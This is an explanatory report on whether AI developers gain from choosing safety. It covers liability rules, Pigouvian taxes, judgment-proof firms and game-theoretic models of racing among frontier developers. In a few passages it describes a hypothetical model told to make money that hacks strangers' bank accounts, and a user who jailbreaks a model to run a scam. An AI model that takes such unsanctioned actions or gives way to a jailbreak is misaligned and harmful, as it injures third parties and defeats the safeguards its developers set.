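# Whether safety pays for AI developers: liability, the pricing of harm, and rewards for safe choices

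## The incentive problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Companies that build AI systems largely decide for themselves how long to test a new model, which safeguards to add and when to release it. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, usually has a slower or more expensive option that would lower the risk to other people. This report calls that option the safe path. For example, the developer could test for another three months or hold back a feature that helps users find security holes.

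A developer that takes the safe path pays for the engineers' wages and computing time, and forgoes sales while it waits. Much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise be harmed, many of whom have never paid the developer anything. Economists have studied this mismatch for about a century, often by looking at pollution, and lawyers who write about AI have borrowed many of their terms. Whether the safe path is also the profitable one depends on how much of the possible harm the developer would have to pay for. Governments can change that amount through liability, taxes, insurance rules, subsidies and legal protection.

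### Private and social cost

The private cost of a decision is the cost the decision-maker bears, and the social cost is the total borne by everyone, including the decision-maker. The two differ when there is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Helbling points out in *Externalities* that these effects are often tiny but become a problem when they are large.

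The British economist Arthur Pigou worked out the consequences in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. He wrote that industrialists attend to what an investment yields them, not to what it yields society. Self-interest sends resources to the right places when the two agree, but not when they diverge. Industrialists can misdirect resources without being bad people, just as most people who drive to work wish nobody ill but still don't take their exhaust fumes into account.

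In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan interviews Weil, a law professor who applies the same reasoning to AI. An AI product may harm people other than its developer and customers, so its price does not reflect that risk. Weil's extreme case is a system with a 50% chance of making its developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain (probability times size) is $50 billion. Its only downside is the loss of the company, so if the company is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is $1 million. The bet therefore looks good on the company's books, even though its executives would die along with everyone else. Filan mentions that US regulators value a statistical life at $10 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion, which exceeds the expected gain even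 without counting future generations.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the problem as a market failure, in which private incentives lead away from the best result for society. Companies have less reason to spend on safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the possible harms from AI fall on third parties. Their example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where someone uses an AI system to make a sexual picture of a real person, and the cost of developing the product does not include the psychological and social harm to the victim. They add that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. It is also unclear whether existing liability law fits, since victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and model developers, application builders,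 deployers and users all share responsibility. They explain why companies might underinvest in safety but do not estimate the shortfall, and the incentive does not prove that any particular company underinvests.

Safety research creates a positive externality. When a developer publishes a method that makes models easier to control, its competitors can use the method for free. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, classes such research as a public good, like national defence, and expects most developers to spend too little on it even if they had to pay for all the harm their systems did. He suggests prizes and subsidies to address this underspending.

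### How courts and governments can make a developer pay

Internalising an externality means making the party that causes a harm bear its cost. Courts do this through tort law, the rules that let an injured person sue for a wrong other than a breach of contract.

Under negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff in the United States must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury in a reasonably direct and foreseeable way. Courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses. This could make it harder for a shop to sue over a week's lost sales if an AI agent disabled its supplier's computers.

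The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a case about a barge that sank with its cargo in New York harbour in January 1944. The barge, the *Anna C*, broke adrift while a tug's crew were shifting barges nearby, and a tanker's propeller holed it. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left the previous afternoon. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B), and that the owner is liable if B < PL. He held that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

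When a precaution lowers a risk without removing it, the Hand formula should compare the precaution's cost with the *reduction* in expected loss. Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, imagine an accident that would cost $1,000 and has a 10% chance of happening. The victim spends $40 on a precaution that halves the chance, which leaves an expected loss of $50. The injurer could remove the remaining risk for $60, but that is more than the $50 it would save, so an injurer who does nothing is not negligent. One party's duty can thus depend on what another party has already done. That is awkward for AI, where a developer, a deployer and a user might each have been able to prevent the same harm.

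Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. American law applies this rule to activities that courts class as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping tigers. Weil wants courts to put the training and deployment of frontier AI in the same class. He thinks the negligence inquiry is too narrow. After a collision, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court might likewise ask whether a developer ran the standard tests without asking whether it should have released the model at all.

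Product liability is the liability of a maker or seller for harm caused by a defective product. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines it to include injury to third parties as well as to buyers. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, but generally need not prove that the seller was careless. Under any of these rules, a successful plaintiff can normally recover compensatory damages, which match the loss. If the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish or deter.

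All of this assumes the defendant can pay. The judgment-proof problem is that a firm ignores the part of a possible harm that exceeds what it could pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that brings a $30,000 judgment. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may then spend too little on its safety. Legislators have remedies, such as the minimum asset requirement that Shavell (2005) discusses.

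A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. The Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017) traces the idea to Pigou's 1920 book and gives pollution as the standard case. The taxpayer pays whether or not an accident follows. Weil, a former advocate of carbon taxes, told Filan that he doubts the tool suits AI, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

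Protection from loss can also lead to moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Shavell notes that a utility with liability cover has less reason to train the operators of its nuclear plant if the insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. A safe harbour, which is legal protection for a firm that meets a stated standard, might reward care or excuse the lack of it, depending on how good the standard is.

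### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a model ready for release. If it releases the model now, there is a 2% chance of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. Delaying for further testing would cut the chance to 1% and cost the developer $500 million. The delay would reduce the expected harm to others from $2 billion to $1 billion. Because that reduction is twice the cost of the delay, the developer should delay under the Hand formula.

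Whether the developer takes it depends on how much of the $100 billion it expects to bear. This assumes the developer cares only about money and is neutral about risk.

| The developer's position | Loss it counts | Expected saving from delay | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not liable, but would lose $10 billion of its own | $10 billion | $100 million | $500 million | Releases |
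| Strictly liable and able to pay in full | $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | Delays |
| Strictly liable, with $20 billion in assets | $20 billion | $200 million | $500 million | Releases |

The developer with no liability still values safety enough to pay up to $100 million for the delay, but the delay costs $500 million. The developer with $20 billion in assets faces the same legal rule as the one that can pay in full, yet it releases without the delay. It would need more than $50 billion in assets for the delay to be worth the cost.

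Under negligence, a developer that takes due care owes nothing. If a court would accept the delay as due care, a developer that delays escapes all of its expected liability rather than half, so the delay pays for any developer with more than $25 billion. (The one with $20 billion still releases without delay, since 2% of its assets is only $400 million.) This fits a general result that Shavell proved: when assets are limited, the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. But even after the delay, a 1% chance of the accident remains, which is $1 billion of expected harm. The victims bear that harm if the developer was careful, whereas under strict liability a solvent developer bears it and has to consider whether the model is worth releasing at all.

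A tax of $1 billion for each percentage point of risk would cost the developer $2 billion if it released now and $1 billion if it delayed. Even the developer with $20 billion would then wait, provided a regulator could tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk in advance.

That proviso is a large one, and it is easy to miss because the example assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A developer that believes the delay would cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% expects to save only $100 million by waiting, so it releases without waiting even if it is liable for all the harm and can pay. Filan suggested to Weil that some of the danger may come from executives who misjudge the risk, rather than from executives who judge it correctly and let others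 bear it. Weil conceded that liability alone would do less in that case, and proposed compulsory insurance, which would give a more cautious party a say. The example also leaves out rivals, who may release a similar model during the delay.

AI also benefits people who neither build it nor pay for it, and these benefits are externalities too. Bengio and colleagues mention useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education. If a research group uses a model to find a new drug, the gain to patients may far exceed the price of the subscription. Suppose that the delay in the example deprived other people of $600 million in such benefits. Its full cost would be $1.1 billion against $1 billion of harm avoided, so society would do better with the prompt release, but the fully liable developer would still delay. Weil argues that liability will slow AI only when the risks begin to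 rival the benefits, because developers, and their customers through higher prices, should be willing to cover smaller risks. That seems right for benefits that customers pay for, but it does not hold for benefits that go to everybody else. A government that charged developers for all the harm they do, without crediting them for any of the benefits to others, could make them too cautious. Even the one-in-a-million bet would break even for the world if the system brought other people $30 billion of expected benefit.

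This kind of arithmetic shows what a developer should do in theory if it wants profit and understands its odds. Experiments can test whether people actually choose that way, because researchers can vary who pays for a harm and observe what participants do, though the stakes are far below $500 million. The history of other industries and the financial accounts, lawsuits and insurance policies of AI companies provide evidence about what firms have done when the safer choice cost them money.

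## What models of competition predict about safety spending

The developer in the worked example had no competitors, so a delay cost it only $500 million. If a rival were a few months behind, the developer could also lose the market by delaying. Economists use game theory to analyse situations like this, where each player's best choice depends on what the others do. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. In several of the models below, the companies race in equilibrium even though all of them would be better off if they all slowed down.

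Economists disagree about whether competition makes AI more or less safe. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different kinds of harm in mind.

### A race in which each team chooses once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. These probabilities depend only on the winner's s, because the other teams never finish.

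A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and the AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between the teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. One team considers choosing slightly less safety than the s that all its rivals have chosen. It wins one time in n, and its AI is then more likely to fail, so the cut lowers its expected payoff by 1/n per unit of safety given up. The cut also raises its chance of winning by 1/μ per unit. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, worth s(1 − e), with its own, worth s, for a gain of es. The loss and the gain are equal when s = μ/(ne). If this value is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

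When μ, the spread in teams' ability, is 1, two fully hostile teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while five run an 80% risk. If hostility is halved to 0.5, two teams run no risk and five run a 60% risk. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because cutting corners seldom changes who wins when teams differ widely in ability.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When two fully hostile teams each learn their own capability, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A weak team learns that it can win only by taking fewer precautions, and a stronger team has to drop some too to stay ahead. The risk stays at 67% if each team can also see the other's capability, because the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If hostility is halved, to 0.5, the risk is zero when the teams know neither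 capability, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

When hostility between teams is very low (0.1, say) and each team knows its own capability, adding a third team slightly reduces the risk, because the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two and can take more safety precautions. At higher hostility, extra teams increase the risk.

### Why a company might join a race it would rather nobody ran

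*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

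They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms keep racing. In an article by the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out of the race, so it might as well compete.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, that the first company to reach AGI gains 20 if there is no catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30%. With no rival, the company should stay out, since it would expect to gain 14 and lose 30. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, the company already expects to lose 30. Joining gives it an even chance of the prize, worth 7, and so reduces its expected loss to 23. Staying out would be the better choice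 only if the company's entry raised the chance of catastrophe above about 36%.

A chief executive could therefore believe that the race is a mistake and still correctly decide that competing in it serves the company's financial interests. The company would also have selfish reasons to want a rule that slowed everyone. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about companies that ask for regulation while they invest billions.

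Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because some of the extra money can go to safety, but raises risk when there are more. They also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer path, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. This result depends heavily on how much they slow down, and other authors are less hopeful.

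### How much of the racing comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three frontier developers. Each developer divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity), which doubles every six months, between serving customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

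The monthly hazard of a catastrophe is [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S), where F is capability, Ḟ is how fast it is rising and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The h term is the danger of using a model of a given capability. The k term is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

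Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also means more months at each level of danger. In Gan's model, the case for delay therefore depends on how productive safety research is. If that research taught developers nothing, a slower takeoff would be more dangerous under the model's calibration, and neither a racing developer nor a cartel of all three developers would slow down.

A catastrophe caused by any of the three developers wipes out the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a company of some value and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it, since customers may switch to a later model. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all were level.

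Gan then asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a developer accepts it. He measures this as a fall in cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over the takeoff period. If the three developers acted as one, they would accept the month for a fall of 0.25 percentage points, which equals their monthly discount rate. A single developer ignores the losses its speed may cause the other two, which triples the required fall to 0.75 points. Its hope of taking the prize from them adds another 7.5 points. A racing developer therefore refuses the delay unless cumulative hazard falls by about 8.3 points, 33 times what the group would require.

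If developers spend 5% of their compute on safety, each puts 50% into capability research in the resulting equilibrium, and the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every developer to maximise their joint payoff, the share falls to 0.06%, the takeoff lengthens to 69 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 5.8%. If every developer had to spend 25% on safety, the probability would be 4.1% under a common rule and 53.6% in a race, because racing developers would undo part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75%.

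The common rule amounts to almost stopping. It looks attractive partly because Gan leaves out the revenue that developers earn along the way, so delay costs them only a discount of about 3% a year. A real company with impatient investors would find 69 months far more expensive. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best version would give a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

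The prize accounts for 91% of the gap between 75% and 5.8% if Gan removes the contest for it first, but only 39% if he removes it second. Removing the contest first, so that speed no longer affects who wins, lowers the probability to 12%. If he instead starts by making developers count the losses they inflict on each other, the probability falls to 33% before he removes the contest. The order matters because the contest and the ignored losses multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the damage behaves as if every private gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large.

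| Three developers in Gan's model | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability in a race | 75% | 25% |
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap that closes when Gan removes the contest before the externality | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes when he removes it after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Mean of those two figures | 65% | 44% |

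On average, the prize matters more than developers' disregard for one another's losses if AI is very dangerous, but less if AI is moderately dangerous.

One developer acting alone achieves little. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut their own research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Gan also doubts that a voluntary pledge by all three would last, because each would gain by speeding up again. (The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so he expects it to leave the race as fast as before.)

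None of these numbers is an estimate of the risk from any real company. The 75% probability and the 18 months are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50% research share, then chose the strength of the contest that would produce it. His calculation therefore shows how strong the prize would have to be if developers raced that fast and AI were that dangerous, but it cannot show that they do race.

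No contest, however strong or weak, produces the 50% share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. The same is true if a 12-month pause would leave a risk above about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from models in use rather than from training new ones.

The 11.8% limit is a problem because surveys of AI researchers report lower median risks, of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that his figure should be higher because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Even if the surveys are right, developers would still race, because at such low risks, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses are enough to push them past the 50% share without any prize.

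The number of developers matters as much in Gan's model as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Two developers would put 11% of their compute into research and run a 53% risk. Four or five would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. In Gan's model each new developer brings its own compute instead of sharing a fixed total, so the two models reach the same conclusion from different assumptions. Gan's figures assume that adding developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard if the research share stays the same. If each new developer also adds its own hazard, developers may individually slow down, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

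Gan uses "externality" only for losses that developers impose on one another, and his model does not include the public. The 5.8% is the risk that three companies would choose if they considered the finances of all three but not losses to anyone else.

### When companies can watch each other and respond

In Gan's model, developers choose their speed once. Real companies can change course when a rival does, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise at a rate α with its own progress and fall at a rate β with its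 rival's.

The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain lasting restraint. Here α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms advance together, so below this cutoff even two perfectly coordinated firms would rather race. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would do better to slow down for a while whatever its rival did. Between the cutoffs, both racing and lasting restraint are possible. The firms would earn more by keeping pace with safety knowledge, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, but neither can bring that about alone.

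In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then slow down too, the pause leads to permanent safety. If the rival will race regardless, the pause earns the firm 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the firm race if it expects its rival to race regardless.

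Restraint is easier when safety progress is faster, the danger is greater, and firms are more patient. A moderate danger is in some ways the worst for cooperation, because it matters to everyone else but is too small to make the firms stop.

Restraint also depends on whether firms can see their rivals' progress. A company may have an internal model that is months ahead of anything it sells. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, it can race and build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if this lag is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

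*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both stop at some finite level of technology, provided the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

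A firm also has less reason to stop first if it thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and when trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so both may wait.

Armstrong and colleagues found instead that knowledge raises the risk, because the teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns it is behind can only cut corners. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can use what they learn to reward restraint. Publishing how capable a model is could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether competitors can still slow down in response. Whether firms can respond to each other also explains why Gan expects a pledge to collapse, while Fudenberg and Koh find that one can hold if the firms expect any breach to start a race.

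### Everyday errors, where competition can help

The harms discussed so far have been catastrophes, but most AI failures are smaller, such as a chatbot that insults a customer or gives bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies errors of this kind and finds that competition between the firms that *use* a model generally makes them spend more on safety.

His example is a group of travel agencies that use chatbots built on the same language model. The model's supplier first decides how much to spend on making it safe, then bargains with each agency over an access fee. Each agency then decides how much to spend on further safety training with its own data, and finally how much to sell. Accidents cost the agency money through lost reputation or penalties.

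The cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the part of the cost that doesn't depend on n, b scales the extra cost of an imperfectly trained model, and β measures how easily the model learns. If β is one half, quadrupling the data halves the cost of accidents, b/n^β.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Suppose two agencies sell moderately similar holidays (0.5 on Tsoy's measure of similarity) in a market of 1,000 customers, and each has costs of 0.4 per sale. Tsoy's formula gives each a profit of 57.6. If one agency cuts its costs to 0.3 by making its chatbot safer, its profit rises by 28.4 and its rival's falls by 6.2. It would therefore pay up to 28.4 for an improvement worth only 22.2 to the two agencies together. Tsoy finds that agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise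 the industry's profit, for the same reason. Customers benefit too, so this is not necessarily too much for society.

The company that supplies the model may instead spend too little on safety. Its safety training helps every agency, but it gets paid only through the access fee, so it has to share the gains. If bargaining gave it half of any gain, it would not spend $1 million on safety worth $1.5 million to the agencies, because it would receive only $750,000. In Tsoy's main model, the supplier suffers no reputational damage and owes nothing for accidents, though he reports that making it liable leads to a similar case. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position, so his favorable finding about competition applies more to their business customers than to them.

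Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards raise safety spending whether they apply to the supplier or to the firms that use the model. Strict standards reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies one supplier and one specialist firm that adapts the supplier's model. It finds that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because a supplier that knows the specialist must meet the standard can leave the safety work to it.

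Tsoy does not find this effect. He attributes the difference to their simpler assumption that safety costs rise with the square of effort, and to their not directly modeling competition between specialists or bargaining over fees. This explanation is plausible, but it does not establish which model fits a given market. Their model might be closer to an industry with one dominant specialist, while his might be closer to one with many similar travel agencies.

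### What decides whether competition helps

Competition raises safety spending in Tsoy's model, where travel agencies try to take business from their rivals by having fewer accidents, but lowers it in Gan's, where developers try to do so by finishing sooner.

One reason for the difference is who bears the harm. A travel agency pays for its chatbot's mistakes, so spending on safety can cut its costs. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* slow down only because a disaster would end their own profits. If an AI system helped criminals steal from strangers while its developer stayed in business as before, the relevant hazard in that model would be zero and the firms would race. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses into account.

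Safety spending also depends on whether buyers can see the danger. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveller the wrong cancellation terms, the traveller will complain within days, and the agency may switch to a better model. But travellers cannot tell whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power station, and even if they could, they might not pay extra to prevent it. A developer that sells chatbots and also races to build the most capable model faces both kinds of pressure. It could well spend heavily on preventing embarrassing answers, which would make its products seem to be getting safer, and too little on preventing rare disasters.

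The remaining factor is how much being first is worth. In Gan's baseline, halving the contest's sensitivity to a head start lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 29 and reduces the risk from 75% to 49%. Doubling it shortens the period to under 15 months and raises the risk to 81%. Nobody has measured this sensitivity for real AI companies. If customers readily switch developers when a better model appears, a few months' lead is worth less than Gan assumes, and a developer gives up less by taking the safe path than its executives may fear.

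## What the theory of liability predicts

The developers in the racing models held back only when a disaster threatened their own profits. Liability gives a company a financial reason to care about disasters that hurt only other people, so it might persuade a company to wait when it would otherwise race. Lawyers disagree about which liability rule would do this best, and about whether any rule can work when the harm is too large for the company to pay for.

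### What a plaintiff has to prove

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an AI model to make money, which the model does by hacking into bank accounts, though neither the user nor the developer intended this. A victim who sued the developer for negligence would have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have prevented the theft. Under strict liability, she would not have to do this. Under either rule, she would have to show that this developer's model took her money, which could be hard because someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

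Proving carelessness is difficult because AI developers do not yet know how to build reliably safe systems. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil predicts that courts will look for an off-the-shelf technique that the developer failed to use, and will find no negligence if none existed. In his example, a developer does all the standard testing before releasing a model. A user then jailbreaks the model (tricks it into ignoring its safeguards) and uses it to run a huge internet scam. The developer would probably owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

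Courts also rely heavily on industry practice. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. This does less to encourage safety if every company is racing. In the worked example, liability for negligence made the delay pay for a developer with more than $25 billion, but only if a court would accept the delay, and nothing less, as due care. If none of the developer's rivals does the extra testing, a plaintiff will struggle to persuade a jury that reasonable care required it.

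Under strict liability, the hard question is whether developing frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity, and a judge must decide it first. Judges consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does, and they are reluctant to classify new activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil told Filan that including frontier AI would be a modest legal step, but that he does not expect courts to take it by default. If a judge did include it, juries would no longer have to decide how much testing was enough. For this reason, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers strict liability the easier rule for courts to apply.

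Courts might be able to lighten the plaintiff's burden without giving up negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposed that when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide, the jury should be free to infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Weil has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would go further, according to The Cognitive Revolution. They would make a developer strictly liable if its model did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and no user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated it. Under both proposals, the victim's case rests mainly on what the model did. But the bills would hold a developer liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, which could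 be a defence under Ramakrishnan's rule.

Negligence liability can also make it profitable for developers not to look for dangers. A developer that tests for a dangerous capability and records the results creates evidence that a plaintiff could use. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures could require companies to keep such records, or make developers strictly liable for some risks, under which evidence of carelessness would matter less. Ramakrishnan, one of the co-authors, has since concluded that no change in the liability rules can adequately solve the problem. He wants the government or neutral experts to check that developers investigate their own risks.

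### How much a careful developer builds

Reasonable care does not remove all risk. Suppose a developer that takes every reasonable precaution is considering selling its model in a new market, where it expects to earn $300 million and to cause strangers $400 million of harm. Under negligence the developer owes nothing, so it enters the market. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm and would expect to lose $100 million, so it stays out. Economists describe this as the difference between the level of care, which both rules affect, and the level of activity, or how much risky work a company takes on, which strict liability also affects.

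A court could in principle find a developer careless simply for entering the market, but courts rarely ask whether an activity was worth its risk, as Weil's comparison with motorists illustrated. For the same reason, he told Filan, a plaintiff usually could not argue that a developer should have built a specialised system for science instead of a large language model.

Strict liability also gives developers more reason to invent precautions. If the developer in this example discovered a $50 million method that halved the harm, it would save $200 million under strict liability. Under negligence it would save nothing, unless courts already expected developers to use the method. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less definite about this advantage than Weil claims. Weil says they accept that only strict liability has it, but they think negligence can push companies beyond what regulators require.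 Their example, however, is a company that falls short of a standard its competitors already meet.

The case for negligence is stronger when AI also helps strangers, because strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it does them without crediting it for the benefits. Ramakrishnan fears that stricter rules would therefore lead developers to withhold useful functions, and argues that courts can weigh these benefits under negligence. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the kinds of AI that benefit strangers. He says that letting developers ignore the harm they do is a poorly aimed subsidy, because it goes to useful and useless projects alike.

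Weil's remedy is better targeted, but someone has to identify the benefits and pay for them. Negligence as courts apply it is also poorly targeted, because if courts never ask whether a developer should have entered the market, they will allow it to enter even when third parties gain nothing.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, makes a different objection to strict liability. Many accident victims already have insurance. If developers had to insure against the same injuries, people would pay for that second policy through higher prices. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, unless the gain in safety exceeds the extra cost of insurance. His objection applies best to ordinary injuries and matters much less for a catastrophe that no policy would cover.

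### When a user does the harm

Suppose a developer releases a model without checking how criminals could misuse it, and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The criminal is to blame but probably cannot pay. If the victims sue the developer for negligence, courts now tend to ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that many developers have publicly acknowledged that criminals could misuse their models, which makes it hard for them to argue that they could not have foreseen it. But some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse. Each American state also has its own tort law, so the outcome could depend on where the case is decided.

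Strict liability may not cover some misuse of AI models. Courts typically do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object after the manufacturer has sold it or otherwise given up control. A developer gives up control when it publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It keeps control if it runs the model only on its own servers, where it can watch for suspicious requests and cut users off. Courts that followed this rule might therefore be stricter with a developer that kept control than with one whose model anyone can download and strip of its safeguards.

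Weil treats misuse separately from misalignment, in which a model pursues something nobody asked it to pursue. His state bills would cover misalignment but not the jailbreak scam, because the user intended that harm. But he thinks safeguards can do more for AI than for guns. AI developers can block some harmful uses and leave the useful ones, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder.

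A model that finds security holes in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, and these uses are hard to separate. A strictly liable developer that had to pay for every break-in the model enabled, but earned nothing from the break-ins it prevented, might withhold the model altogether. A jury in a negligence case could weigh the break-ins prevented against those enabled.

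### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Under either rule alone, the developer with $20 billion in the worked example still released without the delay, because it ignored the $80 billion of harm that it could never pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, January 2024) proposed a way to make a company pay for such a risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger harm that the company had risked.

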